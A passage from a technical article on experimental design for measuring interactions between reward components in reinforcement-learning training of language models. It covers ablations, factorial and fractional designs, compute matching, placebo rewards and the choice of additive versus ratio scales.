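|---|---|---|
| Each reward alone | 000, 100, 010, 001 | e_A, e_B and e_C |
| In sequence (A, B, C) | 000, 100, 110, 111 | e_A; e_B + e_AB; e_C + e_AC + e_BC + e_ABC |
| Leave-one-out | 111, 011, 101, 110 | for A, e_A + e_AB + e_AC + e_ABC; likewise for B and C |
| Leave-one-out plus baseline | the same and 000 | the same, and e_AB + e_AC + e_BC + 2·e_ABC |
| Half-fraction | 100, 010, 001, 111 | each main effect mixed with one pairwise interaction |
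| Full factorial | all eight | every term separately |

### Adding rewards to a baseline

Training each reward alone gives clean solo effects but no information about interactions. In the example, the solo effects predict 60 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 69 for the full reward, which is 1 point off. The prediction is close because the pairwise terms happen to cancel, which can't be seen from these four cells. Adding the full reward as a fifth cell, as Lu and Jiang did, gives the sum of all the interaction terms but not the individual ones.

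A common alternative is to add the rewards in sequence and report the increment at each step. The increments depend on the order:

| Order of addition | Increment for A | Increment for B | Increment for C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Reward B is worth 6 points in one table and 1 in another, although the trained models are the same. The sum never changes, because each intermediate score enters once with a plus and once with a minus:

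(M100 − M000) + (M110 − M100) + (M111 − M110) = M111 − M000

Increments that add up to the total are not evidence that the effects are additive, because they would add up to it whatever the interactions were.

Averaging a reward's increments over all six orders removes the dependence on order. The result, known as the Shapley value, is 5.33 for A, 3.83 for B and 0.83 for C. These also sum to 10. But the calculation needs all eight cells. It also divides each interaction equally among the rewards involved, so the averages don't show whether there was an interaction.

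### What a leave-one-out drop contains

In a leave-one-out ablation, the cell without A is M011 = M000 + e_B + e_C + e_BC. Subtracting it from the full reward's score leaves

M111 − M011 = e_A + e_AB + e_AC + e_ABC

The drop is A's solo effect plus every interaction involving A. With five rewards, there are 15 of these interactions.

In the example, removing A from the full mixture lowers the score by 7 points, removing B lowers it by 5, and removing C leaves it unchanged. Reward C adds 2 points to the baseline, but its interactions (−1, −2 and +1) cancel that gain in the full mixture. Keeping C in this recipe therefore makes no difference to this metric, though C would be worth having if A and B weren't there.

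### A check with one extra cell

Adding the baseline to a leave-one-out ablation makes k + 2 cells for k rewards, and allows a rough check for interactions. Add up the k drops and subtract the total gain:

D = (sum of leave-one-out drops) − (full reward − baseline)

A term involving m rewards appears in m drops and once in the total gain, so subtracting the total gain from the sum of the drops leaves m − 1 copies of it. Solo effects therefore cancel, pairwise terms are counted once, and three-way terms are counted twice.

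For two rewards, D is the interaction contrast, and the k + 2 cells are the full factorial. For three rewards, D is the sum of the pairwise terms plus twice the three-way term. In the example, D is 7 + 5 + 0 − 10 = +2, which matches the result from the pairwise and three-way terms, (3 − 1 − 2) + 2 × 1 = +2.

If D is clearly different from zero, at least one interaction exists. A D near zero doesn't rule out interactions, because terms of opposite sign can cancel. If M111 were 69 instead of 70, the three-way term and D would both be zero, even though all three pairs interact.

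Some cancelling occurs in real data too. Jin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CONCORD-Rec*, trained all eight combinations of three parts of a recommender system. The parts are not rewards, but the algebra is the same. One part (U) trains the system on how much each kind of content helps, another (T) sets the content's influence separately for each piece of an item's code, and the third (C) exposes the system to altered content during training. On a test where 30% of the content was contradictory, their published averages give these effects, in thousandths of a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1:

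| | U | T | C | UT | UC | TC | UTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 3.06 | 1.00 | 5.66 | −0.07 | −0.73 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The total gain is 9.32 and D is only −0.20. A researcher with only five of the eight cells would see almost perfect additivity and miss the overlap between U and C, which is more than three times as large as D. On unaltered content, the same eight systems give a D of +1.33, half the total gain of 2.66. The table reports averages without a measure of spread, so some of the smaller terms may be noise.

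### How precise the check is

Collecting the terms shows how much noise D carries:

D = (k − 1) × full reward − (sum of the k leave-one-out cells) + baseline

Suppose that runs in a cell vary independently with variance σ², and that each cell has n runs. The variance of D is then

σ²·((k − 1)² + k + 1) / n

For two to six rewards, the variance is 4, 8, 14, 22 and 32 times σ²/n. It grows quickly because the full reward's score is multiplied by k − 1, which also multiplies the random error in that score. Repeating the full-reward run more often than the others reduces this effect. With five rewards and one run per cell, seven runs give a variance of 22σ². Three more runs of the full reward reduce it to 16σ²/4 + 6σ² = 10σ².

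*Synthesize and Reward* has the cells for this calculation. Its five components pay a tool-using model for valid calls, for covering the required steps in order, for choosing the right tools and for filling in the right argument values, and penalize surplus calls. Besides the ablation, the paper reports scores for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks, which can stand in for the baseline:

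| | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Total gain | 10.2 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Sum of the five drops | 16.0 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| D | +5.8 | −1.1 | +8.1 |

The most striking result is on T-Eval. Training with the full reward raises the score 1.5 points above the untrained model's, but removing only the validity component leaves it at 74.8, below the untrained model's. One would expect this if the components worked much better together than when some are missing.

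The evidence is weak, though, because the paper gives one score per variant, and with five components the standard error of D is 4.7 times the standard deviation between runs. A standard deviation of about 1.2 points on BFCL would make the standard error as large as D. The true standard deviation may well be higher. When the researchers regenerated the training data with a different model, the same BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, which is more than any of the five drops, and they described the results of that comparison as within noise.

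The baseline is also uncertain. About 8% of the training examples reward the model for making no tool call, and a run with all five components at zero would learn only from those, so it could easily end below 18.8 on BFCL. Each point the baseline drops lowers D by one point, and D would reach zero at a baseline of 13.0. The baseline enters D only once. In the design that trains each reward alone plus the full reward, it enters k − 1 times, so with five rewards an error in the baseline would shift the result four times as much.

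### What a full factorial adds

A full factorial trains all 2^k cells and separates every term. It also uses each run in more than one estimate. With three rewards and one run in each of the eight cells, the main effect of A is the average of the four runs with A on minus the average of the four with A off, which has a variance of σ²/2. If a leave-one-out ablation divides the same eight runs evenly among its four cells, each drop has a variance of σ², twice as much.

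The eight runs also estimate the interaction contrast of A and B, averaged over C on and C off, with a variance of 2σ². Spending all eight runs on A and B alone would be no more precise, and the factorial gives the contrasts for the other two pairs as well. However, the contrast of A and B can depend on C. In the example, it is 3 with C off and 4 with C on, so the factorial's average is 3.5.

Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF once planned an eight-run experiment to compare a standard cage, one of the bearing's parts, with a cheaper one, using four production runs for each. The statistician Christer Hellstrand showed them how to vary two other factors in the same eight runs, the shape of the outer ring and a heat treatment. The cage made little difference. Averaged over the two cages, the relative life of the bearings was 18 with neither of the other changes, 23 with the new ring shape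 alone, 21 with the heat treatment alone, and 106 with both. Adding the gains from each change alone would have predicted 26 for the combination.

*Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization* (Khalili, 2026) used a full factorial experiment to decide which parts of an algorithm to keep. The algorithm searches for the lowest point of a function by replacing weak candidate solutions with new ones. It had four optional parts, including "drift", which displaces new candidates, and "elite refinement", which adds a local search around the best ones. Khalili ran each of the 16 possible combinations 30 times on each of 29 functions, for a total of 13,920 runs, and ranked the combinations on each function.

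Drift made the median rank worse by 2 places. Elite refinement appeared to improve it by 1 place when Khalili counted every run separately, but an analysis that treated each function as one observation found no clear effect. The two parts also interacted, with the benefit of elite refinement disappearing when drift was switched off. Khalili thinks elite refinement had been repairing some of the damage done by drift, and the final algorithm omits both.

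A leave-one-out ablation would have tested elite refinement only with drift on, where it looked useful. Khalili notes that this design alone would have had difficulty revealing that the benefit depended on drift. An experimenter could have found the dependence by removing drift and repeating the ablation on the remaining components, but that second round is easy to skip once the first has produced a list of components that seem useful.

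### Fractions and aliasing

A fractional factorial trains a chosen subset of the 2^k cells. With three rewards, one half-fraction consists of the four cells with an odd number of rewards on: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three. Each reward is on in two cells and off in two, so it seems possible to estimate A's main effect as

(M100 + M111)/2 − (M010 + M001)/2

In the two cells with A on, B and C are either both off or both on, while in the two cells with A off, exactly one of them is on. Comparing A on with A off is therefore the same calculation as comparing the cells where B and C match with those where they differ, which measures the interaction between B and C. Statisticians say that A's main effect and this interaction are aliased. The estimate equals A's main effect plus half the interaction contrast of B and C, averaged over A on and off. Extra runs in these four cells cannot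 separate the two.

The other half-fraction, consisting of the baseline and the three pairs, gives the main effect minus the same amount. In the example, the two halves give quite different pictures:

| Reward | True main effect | From A, B, C and all three | From baseline and pairs | Aliased with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.25 | 4.5 | 6 | B and C |
| B | 3.75 | 3.5 | 4 | A and C |
| C | 0.75 | 2.5 | −1 | A and B |

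Reward C seems helpful in one experiment and harmful in the other. Its main effect is small, and both estimates of it mostly reflect the interaction between A and B, so a half-fraction is the wrong design for studying interactions between three rewards.

Fractional designs become more useful as the number of rewards grows. With five rewards, the 16 cells that have an odd number of rewards on form a half-fraction. In it, each main effect is aliased only with a four-way interaction, and each pairwise interaction only with a three-way one. If interactions among three or more rewards are negligible, those 16 cells are enough to estimate all ten pairwise interactions. With four rewards, the eight-cell half-fraction separates main effects from pairwise interactions but aliases the pairwise interactions with each other, so the interaction between rewards A and B can't be distinguished from the one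 between C and D.

A small fraction can also screen for large main effects first, and the experimenter can train the missing cells later if the results are ambiguous. It is a poor choice when the reward formula itself creates high-order interactions, as Guo and colleagues' all-or-nothing smart-home reward does.

### The cost in training runs

The run counts in the table are for one run per cell. Any serious test needs to repeat each cell with several training seeds, which multiplies the counts by the number of seeds.

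| Design | k = 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and each reward alone | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Adding in sequence | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Leave-one-out plus baseline | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Baseline, each reward alone and every pair | 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 | 22 |
| Smallest fraction* that separates main effects from each other | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
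| Smallest fraction* that also separates pairwise interactions | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Full factorial | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

*A half, quarter or eighth of the full factorial, or all of it where none of these is enough.

With five rewards, there are two ways to estimate all the pairwise contrasts from 16 runs. The first is to train the baseline, each reward alone and every pair. Each contrast then uses four runs, has a variance of 4σ², and measures the interaction with the other three rewards off, without assuming anything about higher-order interactions. The second is to train the half-fraction, which contains 16 of the 32 possible combinations. Each contrast then uses all 16 runs, which lowers its variance to σ², but it is an average over the other three rewards, and the design assumes that higher-order interactions are negligible.

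Even eight runs can take more compute than a team has. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. The main reward comes from a language model that grades each report against a changing list of criteria. Three auxiliary rewards encourage correct formatting, searching and accurate citations. The final run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU hours, so a full factorial over the auxiliary rewards would have taken eight runs of that length, or about 216,000 GPU hours. Shao and colleagues state that this was beyond their compute budget. By comparison, Khalili's algorithm took about three seconds per run on problems larger than those in the factorial.

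Researchers took one model at step 650 and continued training it to step 1,300, with and without the citation reward. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it. They concluded that the gains came from the main reward, not the citation reward.

Branching like this takes little compute and holds the early training fixed, but it tests something narrower than an ordinary ablation does. Both branches had already trained on the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison measures the effect of continuing to use it rather than of using it at all. The result is also a leave-one-out drop, so it includes interactions. The formatting reward also rewards including at least one citation, so it may have partly replaced the citation reward. The result did not hold for the entire run, and the researchers switched the citation reward back on at step 3,350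 because citation quality had fallen.

### Screening first, then completing a pair

With two rewards, the simple choice is to train all four cells. With three or more, a staged design usually gives the most information for a small budget.

The screening stage consists of a leave-one-out ablation, a properly trained baseline and extra runs of the full reward. It shows which components the recipe depends on, and D gives a first indication of interactions. D can miss interactions, so the choice of a pair to study more closely should also depend on how the rewards work. Good candidates are two rewards that encourage similar behaviour, or a reward and another designed to correct one of its side effects.

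*Synthesize and Reward* contains such a pair. The coverage component encourages surplus calls, because each additional call is another chance to match a required step, and the efficiency component penalizes them. The ablation already has three of the four cells needed to test this pair with the other three components on. On BFCL, the full reward scored 29.0, the version without coverage 26.6 and the version without efficiency 25.0. The only missing cell is the one without both:

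contrast = 29.0 − 26.6 − 25.0 + M(neither) = M(neither) − 22.6

The pair would be super-additive in this mixture if a model trained with neither component scored above 22.6, and sub-additive if it scored below. Training this one additional combination would allow the ablation to identify an individual interaction, which it currently can't do.

The next step is to repeat all four cells with new training seeds. If the pair was chosen because the screening runs showed a large drop, reusing those runs would bias the result, since part of the drop may have been luck. The contrast applies when the other rewards are on, which is the relevant condition for deciding what to remove from an existing recipe. Someone building a recipe from scratch would want the same four cells with the other rewards off.

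Staging does not always save runs. With five rewards, testing one pair with four runs in each cell takes 16 runs and gives an interaction contrast with variance σ². The half-fraction also takes 16 runs but gives that precision for all ten pairs, so it is the better choice when the experimenter has no particular pair in mind and can do all 16.

The half-fraction requires training on unusual mixtures, and five of its 16 cells have only a single reward. In *Synthesize and Reward*, a model trained on the efficiency penalty alone could earn the maximum reward without calling any tools. Its score would count as much as the full recipe's in every contrast, so a few failed runs could produce a large interaction estimate that has little to do with the mixtures anyone would use. In such cases, it is safer to screen first and then complete the pair with the other rewards on.

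## Keeping the trained combinations comparable

An interaction contrast is only as good as the match between its cells. Switching a reward off sounds like a single change, but it usually causes others. The remaining rewards may take a larger share of the total weight, each update may become cheaper, and the best learning rate may shift. An experimenter can't hold all of these fixed at once, and the right choice depends on the claim:

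| Claim | Example | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| About a recipe | "Adding B improves our training recipe" | Every other setting in the recipe, including weights, learning rate and number of updates |
| About a budget | "B is worth what it costs" | Total compute, including the cost of computing B; each cell may use its own best settings |
| About the objectives | "Training for honesty makes training for correctness more effective" | The strength of each reward's signal; the result should also survive other settings and run lengths |

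### Zero weight or rescaled weights

The simplest way to remove a reward is to set its weight to zero and leave the other weights unchanged. *Synthesize and Reward* did this for each of its five components, with the same recipe and 350 updates every time. The alternative is to rescale the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. Some reward formulas do this automatically. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) sets each reward's weight to an emphasis factor divided by the reward's standard deviation, then divides all the weights by their total. If a topic reward with factor 2 and a length reward with factor 1 have the same standard deviation, their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Without the length reward, the topic reward's weight becomes 1.

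The two methods can give contrasts of opposite sign. Suppose a correctness reward C stays on throughout, the full recipe gives A, B and C a weight of 1/3 each, and accuracy is 50 + 6·wC + 12·wA + 12·wB + 9·wA·wB:

| Removing a reward means | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| setting its weight to zero | 52 | 56 | 56 | 61 | +1 |
| also rescaling the others | 56 | 59 | 59 | 61 | −1 |

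With rescaling, C has a weight of 1 when A and B are off, so switching on A also lowers C's weight. This is useful for studying how to divide a fixed total weight among several rewards. A claim about adding a reward to an existing recipe is better tested by setting that reward's weight to zero without rescaling the others.

Multiplying all the remaining weights by the same factor makes practically no difference with GRPO, because its normalization cancels the factor. It does matter when the algorithm uses the weighted sum of rewards without normalizing it and also has a KL penalty, because multiplying all the weights by 1.5 is then equivalent to dividing the penalty by 1.5.

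Replacing a reward with a cruder version differs from removing it. One variant in *Synthesize and Reward* kept the penalty for surplus tool calls but dropped its task-specific target for the number of calls. This lowered the BFCL benchmark score by 6.6 points, more than the 6.0 points lost by removing the whole reward for choosing the right tools. These are single scores, but they suggest that weakening a reward can matter as much as removing one, so a report should state exactly what "without B" meant.

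### Normalizing before or after summing

Equal weights don't give rewards equal influence if their spreads differ. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) trained a speech generator with a combined reward for sound quality and resemblance to the target speaker. When the researchers stopped standardizing each reward before adding them, quality improved faster and resemblance more slowly, because the resemblance scores varied less.

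In GDPO, Liu and colleagues normalize each reward before applying the weights, so a weight of 0.5 means the same for every reward. Normalizing after the sum makes a reward's influence depend on which other rewards are on. That dependence belongs in the result if the claim is about a recipe, because a developer who drops B will also change the normalization, but it distorts a claim about the objectives. One remedy is to estimate each reward's standard deviation once, before training, and divide by the same constants in all four cells, without normalizing the sum.

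A small change in normalization can greatly affect results. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trained models to write programs that solve optimization problems, and scaled one reward by an estimate of the highest achievable score. Changing only that estimate lowered the average pass rate over three seeds from 97.8% to 70.4% and raised its standard deviation from 0.15 to 24 points.

### The same updates, tokens or GPU-hours

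Checking a final answer takes almost no computation, but some rewards need a second model or a lot of extra sampling. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a comparison includes this extra computation. They did 1,668 training runs on six small Qwen and Llama models, but tested dense rewards only on the Qwen models.

The baseline was GRPO with a correctness reward on maths problems, which gives every token of a solution the same advantage. The dense reward added to this baseline scores different parts of a solution separately. The procedure cuts each solution at five points and has the model complete it four times from each cut. The share of correct completions estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment's reward is the change in that estimate from its start to its end. The extra completions make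 up 91% of all generated tokens, and the trainer discards them after scoring.

Singh and colleagues preregistered each study, which means that they wrote down the hypotheses and main comparisons before the runs. The plans are in the project's own repository, not a public registry. For 27 of 34 plans, the last edit came before the main training runs began, and six of the others changed only in their comments. Within a study, runs with the same seed shared a stream of training problems and the random draws used in evaluation, so each seed gave a paired difference. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

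| Held equal | Seeds | Effect of adding the dense reward, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates (about 50) | 5 | +1.5 | +1.0 to +2.1 |
| Generated tokens (12.25 million) | 5 | −14.3 | −16.0 to −12.7 |
| Generated tokens, new seeds | 12 | −14.9 | −15.8 to −14.0 |
| GPU-hours, new seeds | 12 | −7.8 | −8.8 to −6.8 |

The comparisons at equal updates and equal GPU-hours were not preregistered, but the effects are large compared with their intervals. On the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates with correctness alone and 50 with the dense reward. The deficit is smaller in GPU-hours because generating the extra completions in large batches takes little GPU time and the trainer does not update on them.

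Part of the deficit comes from the set-up. A limit of 380 tokens cut off 73% of the starting model's solutions, so every run used some of its training to learn to finish within the limit. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points over eight seeds. It was 3.3 points when the dense-reward runs had as much training time as the baseline took to use up its tokens. A reduced version with one completion per cut trailed by 1.1 points in that test, with an interval from −2.8 to +0.5, so it may have been no worse than the baseline.

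The lead at equal updates doesn't always appear either. In a separate study with a higher learning rate and 32 updates, Singh and colleagues found that low weights on the dense reward came within 3 points of the baseline over 14 seeds. A weight of 5 lowered accuracy by 12.4 points over 8 seeds.

A fixed compute budget can also create an interaction between rewards that have no effect on what the model learns. Suppose computing A or B takes as much compute as the rest of an update. A budget that allows 600 updates with neither reward then allows 300 with one and 200 with both. If accuracy rises by 1 point per 100 updates regardless of the rewards, the contrast is 2 − 3 − 3 + 6 = +2, because adding a reward removes 300 updates when the other is off but only 100 when it is on. That +2 is a real saving if the claim is about accuracy for a given amount of compute, but it doesn't show whether the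 objectives help each other.

### A worked interaction: reusing samples

Singh and colleagues also tried to make the dense reward cheaper by getting more out of each sample. Their trainer normally takes one optimizer step on each batch of solutions. With reuse, it takes four. A pilot with three seeds compared all four combinations at equal tokens:

| Accuracy, % | Without reuse | With reuse | Effect of reuse |
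|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 40.8 | 34.9 | −5.9 |
| Dense reward added | 26.0 | 33.7 | +7.7 |

The contrast is 33.7 − 26.0 − 34.9 + 40.8 = +13.6 points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 17.5. Singh and colleagues preregistered this interaction as the change in the baseline's lead, which fell from 14.8 points to 1.2. The dense reward and sample reuse are therefore strongly super-additive, but using neither still gives the best result.

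The token budget probably explains much of this. It limited the dense-reward runs to about 50 batches, so extra steps on each batch could make up for missing updates. The baseline had more than ten times as many batches and didn't need the extra steps. With equal numbers of updates, the contrast could be much smaller. The cells weren't comparable in time either, since the baseline with reuse took 0.82 GPU-hours and the dense reward with reuse took 0.17.

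### The same distance from the starting model

Even several hundred updates can leave a model almost unchanged. *Closing the Loop* (2026) used the KL divergence from the starting model to check whether training was having any effect. The divergence reached 0.084 in a successful run but stayed near 0.0002 in four runs with a low learning rate, after 94 to 421 updates. A reward tested in such a run would seem useless. By contrast, in Singh and colleagues' 32-update study, a weight of 5 on the dense reward produced about 30 times as much KL divergence as low weights did.

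Some researchers therefore equalize the models' distance from the reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simple way to estimate this distance by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the trained and reference models. *GOPO* (2026) measured how far a 1.7-billion-parameter model moved in 500 updates and stopped training larger models once they had moved as far, which took about half as many updates.

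Comparing models at equal distance itself produces an interaction. For small movements, the KL divergence grows with the square of the step size times the variance of the combined reward. The sum of two uncorrelated rewards with the same spread has twice the variance of either one, so a run that stops at the same KL divergence moves only 1/√2 as far along each. If training on each reward alone gains 1 point, training on both gains 1.41 points instead of 2, a contrast of −0.59. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has the same effect. An equal-distance comparison shows which mixture improves most for a given amount of change, but a negative contrast in it doesn't mean that the objectives conflict.

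Comparing the cells at many KL divergences is safer. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of computing the KL penalty by training 18 models with each, at penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.1, and plotting reward against KL divergence. Plotting the four cells the same way would show whether the contrast keeps its sign as KL divergence grows.

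### Tuning and the choice of checkpoint

Developers usually tune settings such as the learning rate for the full reward and then use them in every cell. If tuning adds 2 points to the cell it is done for and nothing to the others, tuning for the full reward raises M11, and therefore the contrast, by 2 points. Tuning for the baseline would also raise the contrast by 2, because M00 has a plus sign in it, while tuning for A alone would lower it by 2. One shared setting is fine for a claim about an existing recipe if the claim is limited to that setting. Claims about budgets or objectives need separate tuning for each cell, with the same number of trials, and the compute for those trials should count toward the budget.

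Singh and colleagues tested how much tuning matters for a method of choosing training problems, rather than for the dense reward. The method uses a filter to predict the model's success rate on 24 candidate problems, then trains the model mostly on those with predictions closest to 50%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points over 54 seeds. Doubling the baseline's learning rate raised accuracy by 1.9 points over 24 seeds, about as much as the filter did.

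On Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling the learning rate lowered accuracy by about 3 points with or without the filter. Starting at the doubled rate and lowering it steadily to zero avoided this loss. Under that schedule, the filter's gain was 0.2 points instead of 0.8, an interaction of −0.6 points with an interval from −1.6 to +0.3 over 24 seeds. Part of the filter's advantage may therefore have come from a baseline that learned too slowly.

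The choice of checkpoint can change a ranking too. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared a reward for exact answers with two rewards that give partial credit for overlapping words, using three seeds each, and reported each run's best checkpoint. Among checkpoints up to step 180, which every run reached, the exact-answer reward came last at all three seeds. The researchers planned longer runs for two of the seeds, and with the later checkpoints included, the exact-answer reward came last at only two of the three seeds. At the other seed, its score rose from 24.9% to 31.8% after step 180 and overtook one of the partial-credit rewards.

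Jayadas and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint from 18 to 31 evaluations on the same tests they used to report results, and they note that this inflates the scores. If a run has levelled off and its evaluations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 18 is on average 1.8 points too high. Equal inflation in all four cells cancels out of the contrast, but a cell whose scores fluctuate twice as much is inflated twice as much. Fixing the checkpoint in advance avoids this problem. If developers would choose the best checkpoint in practice, researchers testing their recipe can do the same, provided they choose it on separate validation data.

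### Placebo rewards

Adding a second reward changes what the model is trained to do, and it also changes the size and noisiness of the training signal. A placebo reward changes only the size and noisiness. The usual way to make one is to shuffle reward B's scores among the responses to the same prompt, which preserves their mean and spread but breaks the link between a response and its score.

Placebos matter because training on meaningless rewards can still improve a model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer test. Researchers disagree about why. Random rewards may strengthen habits the model already has, or the model may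 have seen the test during its earlier training. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the test, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

The choice of baseline can greatly change an interaction contrast. Suppose a second reward also raised that model's score by 29.1 points, and both together raised it by 31. With the untrained model as the baseline, the contrast would be 31 − 29.1 − 29.1 = −27.2. With a randomly rewarded model as the baseline, it would be −5.8. The randomly rewarded model needs to have the same starting model as the other cells, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that two versions of a model changed by different amounts even when they trained on identical responses with rewards decided by coin toss.

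A factorial experiment can use a placebo in place of every "off" setting. This removes the interaction that GRPO's normalization creates. In the earlier example of two uncorrelated rewards that each gain 1 point alone, any second signal of the same spread, real or shuffled, reduces a reward's contribution to 0.71:

| Gain, points | B shuffled | B real |
|---|---|---|
| A shuffled | 0 | 0.71 |
| A real | 0.71 | 1.41 |

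The contrast is zero, whereas setting the weights to zero would have given −0.59. The match is less exact if A and B are correlated, because shuffling B removes the correlation and so changes the spread of the sum.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows how much a placebo can change the interpretation of a result. The researchers gave an agent the extra task of predicting text during training. Agents given the true text scored 69.3%, those given shuffled text 76.0%, and those given random words 73.4%. Doubling the training passes without any text gave only 48.9%. The extra task helped regardless of the text's content. Without the shuffled and random-word placebos, the gain would have looked like evidence that the information in the text was useful.

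Singh and colleagues got the opposite result from a placebo test in the 32-update study, in which they shuffled the dense reward's scores among the parts of each solution. At a weight of 4, accuracy fell 5.2 points from its starting level with the real scores and rose 2.2 with the shuffled ones, a difference of 7.4 points over five seeds (95% interval 4.0 to 11.1). The harm therefore came from what the scores rewarded, not just from adding another large signal. However, shuffling preserved the size of the scores but not the size of the resulting parameter updates, so the two runs still differed in more than what the scores rewarded.

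Testing each reward as off, shuffled and real would take nine cells instead of four. If only one extra cell is feasible, training on A with shuffled B is a good choice. Comparing that cell with A alone shows the effect of having a second signal, and comparing it with A plus real B shows the effect of B's content.

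## The scale on which effects are added

Even with well-matched cells, whether a combined effect is "more than the sum" of the separate effects depends on the scale on which they are added. Percentage points, ratios and log-odds are all reasonable choices, and the same four cells can be super-additive on one scale and sub-additive on another.

### One result on three scales

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of test prompts. Training with either reward A or reward B alone lowers this to 20%, and training with both lowers it to 8%.

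Each reward alone lowers the rate of unsafe answers by 20 percentage points, for a sum of 40, but the two together lower it by only 32. For the rate of safe answers, where higher is better, the interaction contrast is 92 − 80 − 80 + 60 = −8 percentage points.

In ratios, each reward alone halves the harmful rate. Two halvings would bring 40% down to 10%, and the pair does better than that.

On the log-odds scale, the odds of a harmful answer are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 with neither reward and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 with either one alone, so each reward multiplies the odds by 0.375. If the effects add on this scale, using both rewards gives odds of 0.667 × 0.375² = 0.094, or a harmful rate of 8.6%. The pair's harmful rate is slightly lower than this prediction too.

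| Baseline | Predicted harmful rate with both | The observed 8% is |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (percentage points add) | 0% | worse |
| Multiplicative (ratios multiply) | 10% | better |
| Log-odds (odds multiply) | 8.6% | slightly better |

Reward B lowers the rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points when used alone and by 12 when added to A. In relative terms, it removes 50% of harmful answers when used alone and 60% of those that remain after A. A therefore makes B less effective on the additive scale and more effective on the relative scale, and both descriptions are correct. The pair could not have been super-additive on the additive scale, because A and B each remove 20 points from a baseline of 40% and the rate can't fall below zero.

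This kind of disagreement is common. VanderWeele and Knol point out that two factors that both affect an outcome must interact on the additive scale, the ratio scale, or both. In their lung cancer data, smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. Together they multiplied it by 41, which is less than the product of about 53, even though the combined increase in percentage points was larger than the sum of the separate increases. A claim that two rewards interact, without naming the scale, therefore means little more than that both have an effect.

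### What each baseline asks

The additive baseline measures effects as numbers of answers. If a developer expects a million prompts like those in the test, B prevents 200,000 harmful answers in a model trained without A and 120,000 in a model trained with A. Ratios can mislead when absolute numbers matter. In one of VanderWeele and Knol's examples, a drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses cure three extra people in that group and five in the second.

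The multiplicative baseline assumes that each reward removes the same share of the remaining harmful answers whether or not the other is used. Pharmacologists call this independent action or Bliss independence. *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) gives the formula for the combined effect as y1 + y2 − y1·y2, where y1 and y2 are the effects of each drug alone as fractions. Each reward alone removed 0.5 of the harmful answers, so the predicted share for the pair is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. The pair removed 32 of 40, or 0.80.

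Ratios also depend on which outcome one counts. Each reward alone raises the share of safe answers from 60% to 80%, a factor of 4/3. Applying that factor twice predicts that 107% of answers will be safe. Huitfeldt (2022) notes in *Mindel C. Sheps* that ratio models can predict impossible percentages and give different results for an outcome and its opposite.

In 1958, the physician and statistician Mindel Sheps proposed choosing the scale by the direction of a treatment's effect. If the treatment reduces the risk of a bad outcome, one should compare the probabilities of that outcome with and without treatment, as a ratio, and if it increases the risk, one should use the ratio of the probabilities of avoiding the outcome. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) supports this proposal with causal models. It works if the treatment acts on some people and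 not others, independently of what else puts them at risk, and never acts in the opposite direction. Huitfeldt and colleagues call these assumptions strong.

The choice of what to count matters for side effects. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless requests, and either of two safety rewards raises that to 28%. Each reward multiplies the refusal rate by 2.8, so the pair should bring it to 78%. But each reward also multiplies the share of requests the model still answers by 0.8, and on that count the pair should bring refusals to only 42%. An observed refusal rate of 60% would be better than the first prediction and worse than the second. The structure of a task can also help determine what to count. In the toy case where success needs both features, the effects on the success rate multiply exactly, and in the case where either feature is enough, the effects on the failure rate do.

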